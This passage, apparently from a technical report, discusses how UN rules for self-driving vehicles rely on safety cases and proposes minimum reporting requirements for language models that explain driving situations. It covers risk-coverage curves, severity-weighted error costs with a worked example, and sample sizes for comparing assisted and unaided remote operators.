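The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted a second set of rules, for vehicles that drive themselves, in June 2026. Countries have six months from 30 July to object, so the rules can't take effect before the end of January 2027 (United Nations, 2026). They don't cover assisted driving (The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

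Under these rules, manufacturers must show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They must also monitor the vehicles after release and show that their simulators are credible. According to session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, than on tests with a fixed pass mark. None of these summaries mentions explanations or warnings written by a language model.

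Manufacturers also work with industry standards such as ISO 26262, which sorts risks into four classes, from A (lowest) to D (highest), as Atakishiyev and colleagues describe. Judging by their titles, three other standards seem closer to the subject of this report: ISO 21448 (safety of the intended functionality), ISO/PAS 8800 (safety and artificial intelligence) and UL 4600 (evaluation of autonomous products).

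### A minimum report

Since the rules leave much of the argument to the manufacturer, its value depends on what the manufacturer reports. A report on a model that explains or anticipates driving situations should include at least the following:

- The exact version of the model, its instructions, its cameras and its thresholds, all fixed before the test, with the number of cases, scenes and excluded answers.
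- The full risk-coverage curve, with the chosen threshold marked on it, and separate results for cases with sufficient and insufficient evidence.
- Calibration for each condition, such as night, rain and each city, with ranges that allow for clustering.
- The number of errors of each kind, and their total weighted by severity.
- A comparison with the same kind of person doing the same task without the system.

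The full risk-coverage curve matters because a developer could otherwise report only the point that looks best. If one model has a selective risk of 2% at 50% coverage and another has 4% at 90%, we can't tell which is better without knowing each model's risk at the other's coverage.

Weighting errors by severity can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each model answers 1,000 questions about pedestrian crossings. A false report of a pedestrian carries a penalty of 2 points, and a missed pedestrian carries a penalty of 100.

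| | False reports | Missed pedestrians | Total errors | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 1 | 31 | 160 |
| Model B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 510 |

Model B makes a third as many errors as Model A but does three times as much harm. The weighted total is also less certain than it looks, because a few rare errors account for most of it. Model A missed one pedestrian but could easily have missed none or three in another test, which would change its total to 60 or 360. The report should therefore give the error counts as well as the total.

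The comparison with an unaided person probably needs the most testing. In the earlier example, remote assistants made 60 wrong decisions in 1,000 requests with video alone and 50 in 1,000 when they also had a model's summary. The standard error of that difference is about 10 decisions, so the whole improvement could be due to chance. An evaluator would need about 8,100 requests with summaries and 8,100 without them to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of this size. This calculation assumes that the requests are independent. If 81 assistants handle 100 requests each, their decisions are clustered by person, just as the benchmark's questions are clustered by scene, and the study would have to be larger.
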